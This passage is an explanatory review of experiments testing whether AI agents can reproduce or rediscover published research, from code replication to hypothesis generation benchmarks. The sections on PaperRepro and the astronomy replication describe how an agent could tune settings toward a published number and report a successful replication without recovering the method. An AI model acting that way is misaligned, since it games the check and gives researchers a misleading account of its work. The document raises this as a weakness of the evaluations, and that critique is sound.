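averaged over the results. If the authors' code reaches 80 and the agent's reaches 72, the gap is 10%. Code that does not run counts as a gap of 100%. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%. The strongest rival, AutoReproduce, which also draws on the code of cited papers, had a gap of 34.72%, and a simple general-purpose agent had one of about 80%. All of them used Claude Opus 4.5. PaperRepro did best on long-term forecasting, with a gap of 3.27%, and worst on detecting anomalies in time series, with 25.44%.

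To see what each part contributed, Li and colleagues removed one at a time.

| Version of PaperRepro | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.77% | 9.94% |
| Without code from related papers | 21.77% | 25.44% |
| Without pooled conventions | 36.88% | 38.66% |
| Without selecting relevant papers | 44.33% | 47.66% |
| Without feedback from runs | 49.55% | 52.33% |

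Related papers' code mattered least, although more than 70% of the system's first draft came from it in recommendation and time series. Skipping the selection step did more damage than dropping the related code, so code from irrelevant papers seems to do harm. PaperRepro's lead over its strongest rival, AutoReproduce, depended on the pooled conventions. Without them, it did slightly worse than AutoReproduce, whose average gaps were 33.17% in recommendation and 36.47% in time series.

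Feedback from runs mattered most, but that result is the hardest to interpret. The debugging loop aims at the same reference results used to measure the performance gap, so an agent could close the gap by adjusting some setting until the score matched, whether or not the original experiment used that setting. Li and colleagues partly address this by having three experts per task rate how faithfully the code followed the method. PaperRepro averaged 8.45 out of 10 and AutoReproduce 6.23. Those ratings suggest that PaperRepro recovered more of the method, but they don't show how much of the improvement from feedback came from recovering details rather than tuning. Contamination may also have helped, since Claude Opus 4.5 came out in 2025 and some of the test papers date from January of that year.

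### When the number matches and the reasoning does not

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, designed a test in which agents could not aim at the published number. The test uses a single paper whose numbers agents had failed to match in earlier runs. Before returning to that paper, they had agents try to replicate 13 other astronomy papers, all from *Nature* and based on public data. Two rounds of agents, driven by different models, worked on each paper, and a human expert reviewed the problems they recorded. Eleven of the 13 papers were ambiguous, meaning that an agent could not get from the public data to the reported number without making a choice that the text left open. In one, on the large-scale distribution of galaxies, the number of simulations is 330 in the main text but 1,000 and 200 in two parts of a figure, and the number of angular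 bins is not stated.

The figure of 11 ambiguous papers out of 13 sounds worse than it is, because a single open choice is enough to make a paper ambiguous, even if it barely affects the result. Wang and colleagues also warn that some of the problems they list came from faulty text extraction and need checking against the original articles. Their own manuscript also omits method details, leaving the names of the models and the number of runs blank.

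They returned to a 2022 paper by Rix and colleagues about old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. These stars contain few heavy elements, and Rix and colleagues reported that the stars' distances from the centre have a spread of about 2.7 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,800 light years). Every early run confirmed that such stars crowd towards the centre, but the numbers did not agree. When the agents followed the published selection rules, they got nearly 30,000 stars, while Rix and colleagues had used between 18,000 and 20,000.

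Wang and colleagues identified three choices that the text did not settle: how to define the sample, which had three plausible answers, whether to keep stars close to the plane of the galaxy, and whether to correct the distances. They fixed all 12 combinations in advance and ran every one before comparing any result with the published value. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one, at about 2.70, matched. That analysis used one of the three samples, kept the stars near the plane, and corrected the distances.

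The correction matters because astronomers calculate a star's distance from its parallax, its tiny apparent shift as the Earth circles the Sun. The distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by the parallax in milliarcseconds. Parallaxes from the Gaia satellite need a small correction, which Rix and colleagues gave as +0.02 milliarcseconds. For a star with a measured parallax of 0.125, the correction raises the parallax to 0.145 and reduces the calculated distance from 8 kiloparsecs to 6.9.

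Some failures that look like gaps in the text are failures to use what is there. In this case, the paper included the correction. The agents had read the number and carried out the later calculation, but they did not connect the two until the 12 results showed how much it mattered. Lin and Sie saw something similar when models largely ignored the copula even after the text described it.

The matching analysis also does not show that the agents rebuilt Rix and colleagues' reasoning. All 12 analyses ran without error, and the only reason to prefer one is that it gives the published number. An agent tuning towards 2.7 would have stopped at that analysis and reported a successful replication, leaving the difference in the number of stars unexplained. The design also has a weakness, because Wang and colleagues already knew the published value from their first attempt. Fixing the 12 analyses in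 advance stopped them from choosing one as the results came in, but their knowledge could still have influenced which options they included.

### Conventional and idiosyncratic details

These studies involve two kinds of unstated detail. Most researchers in a field would settle a conventional detail the same way, which is often why authors leave it out. PGL's graph of similar items is an example, because FREEDOM's public code already contained a suitable version. A model that has seen enough related work can supply such details, and PaperRepro deliberately collects them in a store of conventions.

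An idiosyncratic detail depends on what the researchers tried or on the particular data they had. One example is why stars are missing from Rix and colleagues' sample. Wang and colleagues list several possible explanations, including an unstated quality cut, removal of duplicates and a different version of the data. General knowledge of astronomy isn't enough to tell which is right, so Rix and colleagues would have to say.

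This difference probably explains much of the contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol's 14% on IdeaAMBIG's gaps and PaperRepro's good results. Ma and colleagues excluded routine settings, and most of their real gaps are questions that someone had to ask a paper's authors or maintainers, so the missing details tend to be idiosyncratic. One person, for instance, needed to know which of two inputs to a forecasting model should receive data from outside sources. Li and colleagues worked in fields where most of a new method's code already exists. They also gave their system that code and let it run experiments, while GPT-5.6 Sol had only the description.

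Knowing the conventions can also mislead a model when a paper departs from them. For example, Lin and Sie's models made the common assumption that the components were independent.

An agent can settle some idiosyncratic details by experiment, such as the missing setting in the invented training recipe, but only if the results show which choice is better. Results can't show this for the spread of old stars around the centre of the galaxy, because a larger or smaller spread is not a better one. The agent can only compare its result with the published number, which becomes less useful as the number of open choices grows. Five choices with three options each would give 243 analyses, and several could produce a value near 2.7 by chance.

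## Experiments that vary how much of the method is revealed

The most direct way to measure what a description reveals is to run the same agent on the same task several times, changing only how much of the method it can see. Any difference between the scores then comes from the description or from chance.

### Hints for a faster training script

Zhao and colleagues took their tasks from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed prediction error on held-out web text in the shortest time. All contestants use eight Nvidia H100 processors. By May 2025, they had cut the time from 45 minutes to less than 3 over 21 records. The training script and a summary of the changes are public for each record.

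In each task, the agent starts with the script of one record and tries to match the next. Zhao and colleagues skipped a record that came purely from upgrading a software library, which left 19 tasks. For each task they prepared three hints, which DeepSeek-R1 drafted and people corrected:

- *Pseudocode* sets out the change to the code step by step.
- *Text* describes the change in ordinary prose.
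- *A mini-paper* presents it as a short research article.

The agent received no hint, one hint, the pseudocode and text hints together, or all three hints. Its score was the fraction of speedup recovered, (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_record), averaged over the 19 tasks.

Suppose the current script takes 600 seconds and the next record takes 480. An agent whose script takes 552 seconds scores (600 − 552) / (600 − 480) = 0.4. If a later record cuts the time from 180 seconds to 174, an agent that reaches 177 seconds scores 0.5, and one that slows the script to 183 seconds scores −0.5. Every task has equal weight in the average, so three seconds on a late record can count as much as a minute on an early one.

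Zhao and colleagues tested four models in five scaffolds, with three runs of each combination. An agent could try up to 20 scripts per run, each limited to an hour. Without a hint, no combination of model and scaffold averaged more than 0.20. The table shows the scores with hints, averaged over the five scaffolds.

| Model | Pseudocode | Text | Mini-paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
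| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The highest score in any single scaffold was 0.46, for o3-mini with all three hints. That scaffold starts with three scripts, then either repairs a broken one or improves the best one so far. With pseudocode alone, o3-mini scored 0.43 in the same scaffold, so the other two hints added little. In the simplest scaffold, which writes separate scripts and keeps the fastest, adding those two hints to the pseudocode lowered o3-mini's score from 0.40 to 0.24.

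With only a text hint, o3-mini scored between 0.16 and 0.26, depending on the scaffold, which is close to what agents scored with no hint. A text hint reveals the idea, while pseudocode also reveals much of the implementation, so the idea alone helped o3-mini little. DeepSeek-R1 gained most from having all three hints together, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well with any of them. How much a description helps therefore depends on the model, and testing one model can't show how much it helps others.

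Giving agents a relevant document does not always help. Record 12 came from adopting FlexAttention, a tool for writing fast versions of attention, the step in which a model weighs the words it has read. FlexAttention came out in August 2024, possibly after the knowledge cutoffs of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, so Zhao and colleagues added its introductory blog post, with usage examples, to the agents' instructions. The score on that record fell from 0.10 to 0.06 for o3-mini and from 0.09 to 0.07 for DeepSeek-R1.

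Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the faster scripts resembled the contestants'. They used a model trained on code to turn each script into a list of numbers, then measured how far the agent's script had moved from the old record towards the new one. Scripts closer to the human solution tended to be faster, though the correlation was modest. It was stronger with richer hints.

In all of these tasks, the agent starts from a working human-written script. Zhao and colleagues also had o3-mini work through the records in order, with all three hints, starting each task from its own previous script. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human script, it recovered 60% of the second. Errors and missed gains carried over from one task to the next, so scores on single steps overstate how well such an agent could rebuild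 a method made up of many improvements.

### The same contest with 2026 models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the hint-level experiment with newer models, though researchers have tested 2026 models on the speedrun without describing the method.

In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models worked on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The company gave each agent a tuned starting script that needed 3,290 steps and told it that a better method existed. The best result claimed by a human was 2,600 steps. The agents had no internet access and ran for up to nearly nine days. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing (3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 81.7% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%.

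The 81.7% is calculated like the fraction of speedup recovered, but it isn't comparable with the 2025 scores. It covers one large gap instead of 19 small ones, and a method that saves steps may make each step slower. Fable 5 also had 8.7 days, and after the first 24 hours it had reached 3,010 steps, which closed 41% of the gap. Prime Intellect launched most models at least three times and continued the best run, so its ranking reflects results closer to a best attempt than an average one.

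Even so, some 2026 models can get most of the way to a human result with no description of it, and the better they do unaided, the less a hint can add. Prime Intellect found that almost every model arrived at the same winning ideas, all similar to published ones, but that the models differed in how they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run or a crash they had caused. Stronger ones repeated borderline experiments and went back to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that hurt individually but helped together.

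GPT-5.5's results suggest that access to other people's work helps, though extra computing could explain much of the difference. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both beat the human figure of 2,990 steps, and Opus 4.7 reached 2,930. In the later offline test, GPT-5.5 reached only 3,234. Agents in the company's earlier experiments concentrated on other contestants' submissions, so they could evidently read them. But those agents also had two weeks and about 10,000 training runs between them, while GPT-5.5's offline result came after about a day.

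Other tests without a description of the method have produced much lower scores. In Intology's *NanoGPT-Bench*, coding agents recovered 9.3% of human progress. They used most of their compute to tune hyperparameters and rarely tried new algorithms.

The origin of the records helps explain what a no-hint task demands. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classified the 77 records that contestants had set by March 2026. Among the first 20, which are nearly the same ones that Zhao and colleagues used, only one introduced an original idea: Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights. The others applied or adapted existing techniques. So in most no-hint tasks, the missing idea was a known technique that the agent had to select from the many it might try. Among later records, a third introduced original ideas, and a benchmark built on those would test something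 harder. (Many of the records were also public before the newer models finished training, which raises a problem of contamination.)

Agents can also gain speed in ways unrelated to the next human record. One system, Station, found that compiled code was silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. The no-hint score includes gains like this one.

### Deleting functions from published code

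Kim and colleagues vary how much of an experiment's code the agent can see. Their benchmark, AutoExperiment, uses four machine-learning papers that other researchers had already replicated. From the released code, they chose 85 functions, averaging 26 lines, that the experiments need to run. They remove one or more of these functions, and the agent has to rewrite them and get the experiment running again.

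With one function missing, the best model passed 36.5% of tasks. With two missing, the best pass rate was 9.6%, and with five missing, most models passed almost none. Part of the drop from one missing function to two occurs because the model must write both correctly. If a model wrote each function correctly 36.5% of the time, independently of the other, it would write both correctly 0.365 × 0.365 = 13.3% of the time.

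| Model | One function missing | Two missing | Two missing, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

All four models did somewhat worse than this simple estimate. Kim and colleagues tested only 94 pairs, and 9.6% of those is nine successes, so some of the shortfall may be chance. Some shortfall is also to be expected, because the agent had twice the work under the same limits on time, money and actions, and because deleting a second function removes a clue to the first.

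In one task, the missing function computes a training penalty called RRR, which discourages an image classifier from relying on anything outside the marked object in a picture. The agent could see the function's name, a comment describing its purpose and inputs, and neighbouring functions that compute similar penalties. The paper supplies the formula, which adds up the squared importance of everything outside the object. A model that already knows this family of penalties could write the function from the code alone.

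That helps explain why GPT-4o did almost as well without the paper as with it when one function was missing. Kim and colleagues then picked out the relevant passages by hand for each function, which didn't help significantly either. They noticed that the agents tended to imitate the style of the surrounding code more than they followed the paper. In a separate experiment on what agents could see of the code, those that retrieved no other code passed 13.9% of tasks, while those that received it passed between 33.3% and 41.7%, depending on how the scaffold selected it. So the surrounding code was worth at least 19 percentage points, and the paper about one. (The percentages suggest a sample of only 36 tasks.)

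The paper's text mattered more when more functions were missing, so a published paper is least useful to someone who already has most of the code. These results come from tests of 2024 and early 2025 models on only four papers, all with well-documented code.

### What repeated attempts add

An outsider who wants to rebuild a method can try more than once, but on AutoExperiment's single-function tasks five attempts raised GPT-4o's pass rate only from 35.3% to 48.2%. If every attempt at every task had the same 35.3% chance of success, independently of the others, five attempts would do far better:

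1 − (1 − 0.353)⁵ = 1 − 0.113 = 88.7%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows the same pattern. It rose from 31.8% to 42.2%, where independent attempts would have given about 85%.

The calculation is wrong because it assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If GPT-4o instead succeeded 73% of the time on 48% of the tasks and never on the others, one attempt would solve about 35% of the tasks and five attempts would solve about 48%, as Kim and colleagues observed. Other mixtures of easy and hard tasks would also fit these two figures, but all of them include many tasks that GPT-4o has little or no chance of solving.

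Repeated attempts mostly help when the agent has the right approach but makes a slip. The first version of the code crashed in 69.4% of runs, and the agent got it working again in 29.1%, so slips are common. When the model can't infer what the missing function should do, it will probably make the same wrong guess each time, so going from one attempt to five may change little. A better description is likely to help more.

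Kim and colleagues also asked the model to choose the best of its own five versions. Its choice did better than a single attempt but fell well short of the 48.2%.

### Eight levels of information

Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 5, at eight levels of information. Their main aim was to check whether deep-learning methods in scientific journals outperform simpler ones. They gave the model each paper's prediction problem, such as estimating how well a mutated enzyme works, and asked for a reasonable baseline. The model wrote one script, which could run for up to 30 minutes without a graphics processor or pretrained weights.

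The score, simple baseline strength, has the same structure as the fraction of speedup recovered:

strength = (model's score − trivial score) / (published score − trivial score).

The trivial score comes from a rule such as always predicting the average. A strength of 0 means the script did no better than that rule, and 1 means it matched the published method.

Ellington and colleagues varied how much information the model received on nine tasks. At every level, the model received a specification with the measure of success and the names and types of the data columns. It never received the study's code, and the testers masked reported scores in the paper's text.

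| Paper text | Data | Median strength |
|---|---|---|
| Full paper | All training data | 0.88 |
| Abstract | All training data | 0.83 |
| None | All training data | 0.82 |
| Abstract | Half the training rows | 0.80 |
| Abstract | A tenth of the training rows | 0.62 |
| Abstract | No training data, but the inputs to predict from | 0.17 |
| Abstract | No training data or inputs | 0.00 |
| None | No training data or inputs | 0.00 |

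Removing the paper altogether lowered the median only from 0.88 to 0.82. The typical loss on a single task was about 0.01 and wasn't statistically significant. Removing the training data lowered performance much more. Only the last three rows differ significantly from the first, though with nine tasks the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

The score measures only prediction accuracy, so these results don't show that the model could recover the published methods. In the larger part of the study, the median strength across 36 tasks was 95.5%, and on 12 tasks the script did at least as well as the published method. More than half of the scripts that produced a score used gradient-boosted trees, a standard technique that combines many small decision trees. The prompt didn't ask the model to rebuild the paper's method. On the nine tasks, then, an outsider who wanted only accurate predictions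 would have needed the data far more than the paper.

One missing instruction may explain a large gap between two scores on the same task, estimating finger forces from recordings of muscle activity. Always predicting a constant gives an error of 5.59, and the published method has an error of 1.95. The model scored 1.01 in the 36-task study, an error of about 1.91, but only 0.15 when given the full paper in the eight-level test, an error of about 5.04. The only instruction that Ellington and colleagues name as missing from the eight-level version was to build a separate model for each person and direction of movement. They didn't test whether restoring it would close the gap. If it would, that instruction improves the score on this task more than the rest of the paper does.

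### Measuring hints in bits

All of these experiments compare a few descriptions that the researchers wrote or chose in advance. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) instead measures how much information a model needs to arrive at a paper's central idea.

The procedure resembles the game of Twenty Questions. The model under test has no access to the target idea. It asks a multiple-choice question, such as which field the paper belongs to, and assigns a probability to each answer. A second model, the guide, is given a summary of the paper and selects an answer. If the first model assigned that answer probability p, the answer counts as −log₂ p bits, so an answer with a 50% probability counts as 1 bit and one with a 1-in-8 probability counts as 3. The questions continue until the model under test proposes an idea that an LLM judge accepts as equivalent to the target.

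Wen and colleagues illustrate this with ResNet, an image-recognition network in which each layer learns a small correction to its input. The model generates a question about the field and gives computer vision a probability of 0.30, so the guide's answer provides 1.74 bits. After three answers totaling 7.38 bits, the model generates the right idea.

K also puts a lower limit on the model's chance of having the idea unaided. If the same model runs without a guide and picks each answer at random according to its own probabilities, the chance that it picks exactly the guide's answers is the product of those answers' probabilities, which is 2^(−K), or about 1 in 167 in the ResNet example. Other sequences of answers might lead to the same idea, so the true chance may be higher.

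Wen and colleagues tested five models on 87 deep-learning papers from May to September 2026. Each model first worked down a fixed tree of 3,035 research topics and chose among 11 types of contribution, then asked its own questions about the details. To pass the stricter of two judges, a proposal had to recover the paper's central object of study and its defining mechanism, but it didn't have to match names or minor features. In an example from outside the 87 papers, a proposal for a shared library of agent skills passed without mentioning that the original system built some of its skills from GitHub repositories.

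| Model | Median cost under the stricter judge |
|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 102.4 bits |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69.9 bits |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra combined | 55.8 bits |

In the combined version, the procedure picks one of the three models at random, so it benefits whenever any of them can easily reach an idea. For comparison, GLM 5.3 needed a median of 1,147 bits to encode a summary of the idea word for word.

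Seventy bits is about nine characters of plain text at eight bits each. An ordinary hint, such as a published abstract or a remark in a talk, would have to contain more information to have the same effect, because it is less efficient than the guide, which has access to the target and answers the specific questions the model asks. A better set of questions might need fewer bits, though, and Wen and colleagues capped spending on each run, so their figures are upper limits on what the models need.

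The figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a model can do alone. A figure of 69.9 bits means the model has at least about a 1 in 10²¹ chance of reaching that idea in one unaided run, and the real chance could be far higher. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the figure as a threshold for producing good ideas, because a model may have many good ideas and still be unlikely to arrive at one particular paper's. The figure also covers only the idea, so a model that reaches it still lacks the code and the settings.

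## Recovering a paper's central idea from earlier literature

Wen and colleagues' procedure depends on a guide who already has the answer, whereas an outsider trying to anticipate a discovery has only the earlier literature. To test how much a model can do with that literature, researchers withhold a published paper and ask the model to propose its central idea.

### Background plus inspirations

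*MOOSE-Chem* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this kind on 51 chemistry and materials papers, nearly all from *Nature*, *Science* and *Nature*'s sister journals. The papers went online in 2024, after the October 2023 training cutoff of GPT-4o, the model tested.

Chemistry doctoral students divided each paper into a background, its inspirations and a hypothesis. The background is the research question, sometimes with a short survey of existing methods. The inspirations are earlier findings, usually one to three, that nobody had connected to that question. The hypothesis is the idea that comes from combining the background and inspirations. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. The background is the problem of adjusting a many-layered model to fit data, the inspiration is the chain rule from calculus, and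 the hypothesis is backpropagation.

If most ideas arise this way, the chance of getting from a background b to a hypothesis h can be split into steps. With one inspiration i, it is

P(h | b) ≈ P(i | b) × P(h | b, i),

where the first factor is the chance of picking the right inspiration from the literature, and the second is the chance of combining it with the background correctly. Suppose a model finds the inspiration half the time and then combines it correctly 40% of the time. It reaches the hypothesis in 20% of attempts. Each further inspiration adds another pair of factors.

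In the MOOSE-Chem system, GPT-4o reads titles and abstracts 15 at a time, keeps three from each batch, and repeats the process on the papers it kept. It then combines the background with each remaining paper in several ways, criticises and revises the combinations, and merges the best parts. Chemists graded the results from 0 to 5 by comparing them with the real hypothesis. The table shows the best score for each of the 51 papers, first when the system received only the true inspirations and then when it had to find them among 300 papers.

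| Score | Meaning | True inspirations supplied | Inspirations to be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All the key points (or three of them), and no apparent flaw in anything added | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | The same key points, but with flawed additions | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | Two key points | 22 | 19 |
| 2 | One key point | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | At least one key point, but used differently | 2 | 8 |
| 0 | No key point | 0 | 6 |

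Twenty-one papers scored 4 or 5 when the system was given the inspirations, but only 2 did when it had to find the inspirations itself. The run without supplied inspirations also used versions of the question and survey that didn't hint at the answer, which may explain some of the drop. However, that run should have had an advantage in grading, because chemists graded up to four hypotheses per paper, compared with only two in the other run.

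GPT-4o did reasonably well at the search, keeping 83.7% of the true inspirations after two rounds that cut the 300 papers to 12. But it couldn't tell which of the 12 they were, so it also built hypotheses on the wrong ones. In one run with 300 papers it wrote 7,659 hypotheses, of which 4,899 used no true inspiration and only 302 used two. The scores in the table overstate the system's performance, because the chemists graded only the hypotheses that GPT-4o, given the real answer, had rated closest to it.

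### Finding, composing and ranking

*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to 1,386 papers from 12 disciplines, all from 2024 or later. A language-model program split each paper into its parts. Doctoral students checked the results for 62 papers and found no major error in 57. ResearchBench tests models from 2024 on each step separately.

*Finding inspirations.* The model receives the research question and about 75 earlier papers, two or three of which inspired the target paper's central idea. The others range from papers the target cites to papers from unrelated disciplines. The model narrows the list to 15 papers and then to three. GPT-4o, the best model, kept 83.4% of the true inspirations in the list of 15 and 45.7% in the list of three. Random choices would have kept 20% and 4%.

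In the hypothesis composition task, the model receives the true inspirations and writes a hypothesis, which an LLM judge scores from 0 to 5. Qwen Plus did best, averaging about 2.9 points, or 57.5% of the maximum. A score of 2 means the hypothesis gets one key point right, and 3 means it gets two right.

In the ranking task, the model compares the real hypothesis with 15 alternatives, one at a time, and picks the better of the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the real one 81.6% of the time and GPT-4o 59.6%. Several models did no better than chance, largely because they tended to pick whichever hypothesis came first. When Liu and colleagues swapped the order, Llama 3.1 8B switched its choice to the other hypothesis on 91.7% of pairs.

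Liu and colleagues argue that a model that performed all three tasks perfectly would make the whole discovery. That may be true, but none of the models was close to perfect, and the separate scores don't show how often a model would succeed at all three in a row.

### What curated inspirations give away

The composing test also gives the model a large part of the answer. To find a paper's inspirations, the ResearchBench program searches the paper itself for passages such as those beginning "Motivated by" and selects the earlier works they cite. It then discards any that the hypothesis doesn't need and checks that the question, the survey and the remaining inspirations together cover everything in the hypothesis. The model therefore gets everything it needs and nothing extra, although choosing what to combine is much of the work in real research.

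This help can be estimated in bits, the unit Wen and colleagues used. There are 2,775 ways to choose two papers from 75, so naming the right pair takes log₂ 2,775 ≈ 11 bits if all pairs are equally likely. Naming the right pair from a million papers takes about 39 bits. A shortlist of 75 that is certain to contain the pair therefore provides up to 28 bits, and the pair itself up to 39. Both are upper limits, because a model that knows the field would never have considered most of the million papers. But they are large relative to the median of 69.9 bits that Claude Fable 5.1 needed to reach a complete idea.

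The research question can also contain clues. One ResearchBench paper proposes an absorber for terahertz radiation made from a grating of AlCuFe quasicrystal (an alloy with an ordered but non-repeating structure) on gold. The extracted question asks for an absorber that is tunable, easy to fabricate, sensitive enough for sensing and able to absorb in several bands. The paper's abstract claims most of these properties for its device. The question doesn't mention the quasicrystal, but a model could find it if the supplied inspirations included a paper about that material.

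### Solving the problem without matching the paper

Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *AInstein*, gave their models no literature, so the models could draw only on their training. The test used 1,214 papers accepted at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. One language model condensed each abstract into a problem statement of two or three sentences, with instructions not to hint at the method. Another proposed a solution in three to five sentences, and then criticised and revised its own draft. A second critic accepted the revised draft or sent it back. Half of the problems needed no more than about six model calls.

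An LLM judge scored each proposal on two questions. The success rate is the share of proposals that solve the stated problem, in the judge's opinion. The rediscovery rate is the share that arrive at the paper's own approach. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did best, with a success rate of 74.05% and a rediscovery rate of 19.11%. With a different judge, the same proposals scored 84.12% and 17.88%, so the choice of judge affected the success rate much more. (One of the two judges was GPT-OSS-120B itself, and the paper is inconsistent about which judge gave which figures.)

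Judges therefore accepted more than half of the proposals as solutions even though the proposals did not match the paper. Mishra and colleagues take this gap of about 55 points as evidence that the models solve problems rather than recall papers, since a model relying on memory would tend to give the published answer. The gap does show that many problems have several plausible solutions, so a proposal can differ from the paper without being wrong. But the success rate is generous, because nobody implemented the proposals.

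A study with human experts has the same limitation. Twenty researchers compared a model's proposals with published solutions to problems from ICLR 2026, without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they thought the model's proposal solved the problem better in 73.5% of comparisons. The published methods had normally been tested in experiments and the proposals had not, so the researchers may have been judging how convincing a short description sounded. They also agreed only weakly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

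In one case, models saw only a problem statement, which asked how an associative memory, a network that retrieves stored patterns, could capture hierarchies, "given that Euclidean representations distort deep tree-like structures". Two models independently proposed moving the memory into hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits trees, as the paper had done. But the statement had already ruled out Euclidean (flat) geometry, and hyperbolic space is the usual alternative.

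In another case, the problem was to speed up an agent that must wait for each action to finish before taking the next. The published method borrows from computer processors, which predict the next steps, carry them out early and discard the results of wrong predictions. The models proposed storing earlier results and compiling the agent to run locally, which are reasonable ways to save time, but neither model proposed carrying out predicted steps early.

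### A bibliography without the paper

*Reconstruction*, a benchmark from August 2026, gives models each paper's own reference list, which falls between a set of curated inspirations and no literature at all. It covers 643 papers, of which 120 are oral presentations at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning and 523 are articles from *Nature*'s journals for astronomy, chemistry, materials, medicine and physics.

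For each paper, the testers collect the references and keep only those dated before the paper's publication date. They give the model the title and abstract of each remaining reference under a neutral label such as "ref-001", but not the paper itself. In a single call, the model writes five different hypotheses, each with a title, a short summary and the references that support it.

Six other models then compare each hypothesis with the paper's real title and abstract and answer only yes or no. A match requires the same problem and essentially the same mechanism or claim. For one physics paper, about how a condensate of magnons (quantised magnetic waves) acquires a common phase, Claude Opus 4.8 suggested making two condensates interfere. The judges unanimously rejected this because the paper had tracked the phase of one condensate against an external reference.

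Averaged over the judges and the six fields, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest match rate of the seven models at 13.3%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol Pro at 12.8%. Qwen3.7-Max had the lowest at 5.9%. Machine learning was the hardest field for most models, and Opus 4.8's match rate there was 8.2%.

These figures are for single hypotheses, but a model gets five tries per paper. For the best single model in each field, at least one of the five hypotheses matched on 55.1% of papers, though a reader of all five would not know which one was right.

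A paper's reference list reveals less about its central idea than curated inspirations do, because it mixes the works that led to the idea with dozens of others. But the paper's authors compiled the list after they had the idea, and if they borrowed a technique from another field, they probably cited its source. A researcher working before the paper appeared would not have had this list, so the match rates overstate how well a model could recover the idea from the open literature.

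### Why four models together scored higher

The testers also combined the four best models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. Each writes five hypotheses from the same references, which gives 20 candidates in five groups of four. The other models review each candidate, and its author model may revise it. A tournament then picks a winner from each group. In every match, the two models that wrote neither candidate vote for the candidate that better fits the idea implied by the references. They vote twice, with the order swapped, because models often favour whatever they read first. None of the models can search the web or see the paper.

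This pipeline's match rate averaged 36.0%, ranging from 22.9% in machine learning to 41.6% in medicine. The average was about 2.4 times the 14.5% that the best single model scored when only the other three top models judged it. The testers don't attribute the gain to collaboration alone, partly because the pipeline picks five hypotheses from 20, while a single model has to submit all five of its own. To see how much selection could explain, they calculated what different ways of choosing five of the 20 unrevised hypotheses would have scored.

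| How the five hypotheses are chosen | Match rate over all 643 papers |
|---|---|
| One at random from each group (expected value) | 12.6% |
| All five from the best single model in the field | 14.6% |
| The best in each group, chosen by looking at the judges' verdicts | 30.8% |
| The pipeline, after review and revision | 35.6% |
| The best five of all 20, chosen by looking at the judges' verdicts | 44.5% |

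The pipeline did better than a perfect choice from each group of unrevised hypotheses, so selection alone can't explain its score if the judging was equally strict. The revisions probably helped, but they also made the hypotheses longer. The pipeline's hypotheses averaged 114 words and the single models' averaged 56, and a longer hypothesis has more chances to mention the right mechanism. The judges also differed. Each of the four models judged the hypotheses that the other three wrote, and Claude and GPT are more lenient than Kimi and GLM, so changing which models judge which hypotheses can shift the score.

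The testers chose the four models for their scores on the same 643 papers, which may slightly inflate the team's score, and the pipeline used more computing. They plan to compare it with a single model that also writes 20 hypotheses, which will go through the same review, tournament and judging. Until someone does that, we won't know how much of the gain depends on using several different models.

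The pipeline also found the right idea on few additional papers. At least one of its hypotheses matched on 57.1% of papers, only two percentage points more than the best single models managed. That figure is somewhat low because the pipeline's judges skipped their own hypotheses, so each saw only 3.75 per paper on average. Where a single model had any match, about 1.3 of its five hypotheses matched on average, compared with about 2.3 of the 3.75 for the pipeline. So the pipeline mostly produced more versions of the right idea on papers where one model might have found it anyway, which is still useful to someone who can pursue only one of the five hypotheses.

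### Papers from after the knowledge cutoffs

To check for contamination, the testers looked up the earliest date on which each paper was public, including as a preprint, and compared it with each model's knowledge cutoff. Of the papers, 5.1% were public before Gemini 3.1 Pro's cutoff and 63.3% before Kimi K3's cutoff of 22 March 2026, the latest of any model. They then separately scored the 236 papers that became public after that date.

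| | All 643 papers | 407 papers public by 22 March 2026 | 236 papers public later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, six judges | 13.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, judged by the other top three | 14.5% | 15.9% | 12.4% |
| Pipeline of four models | 36.0% | 39.6% | 31.1% |

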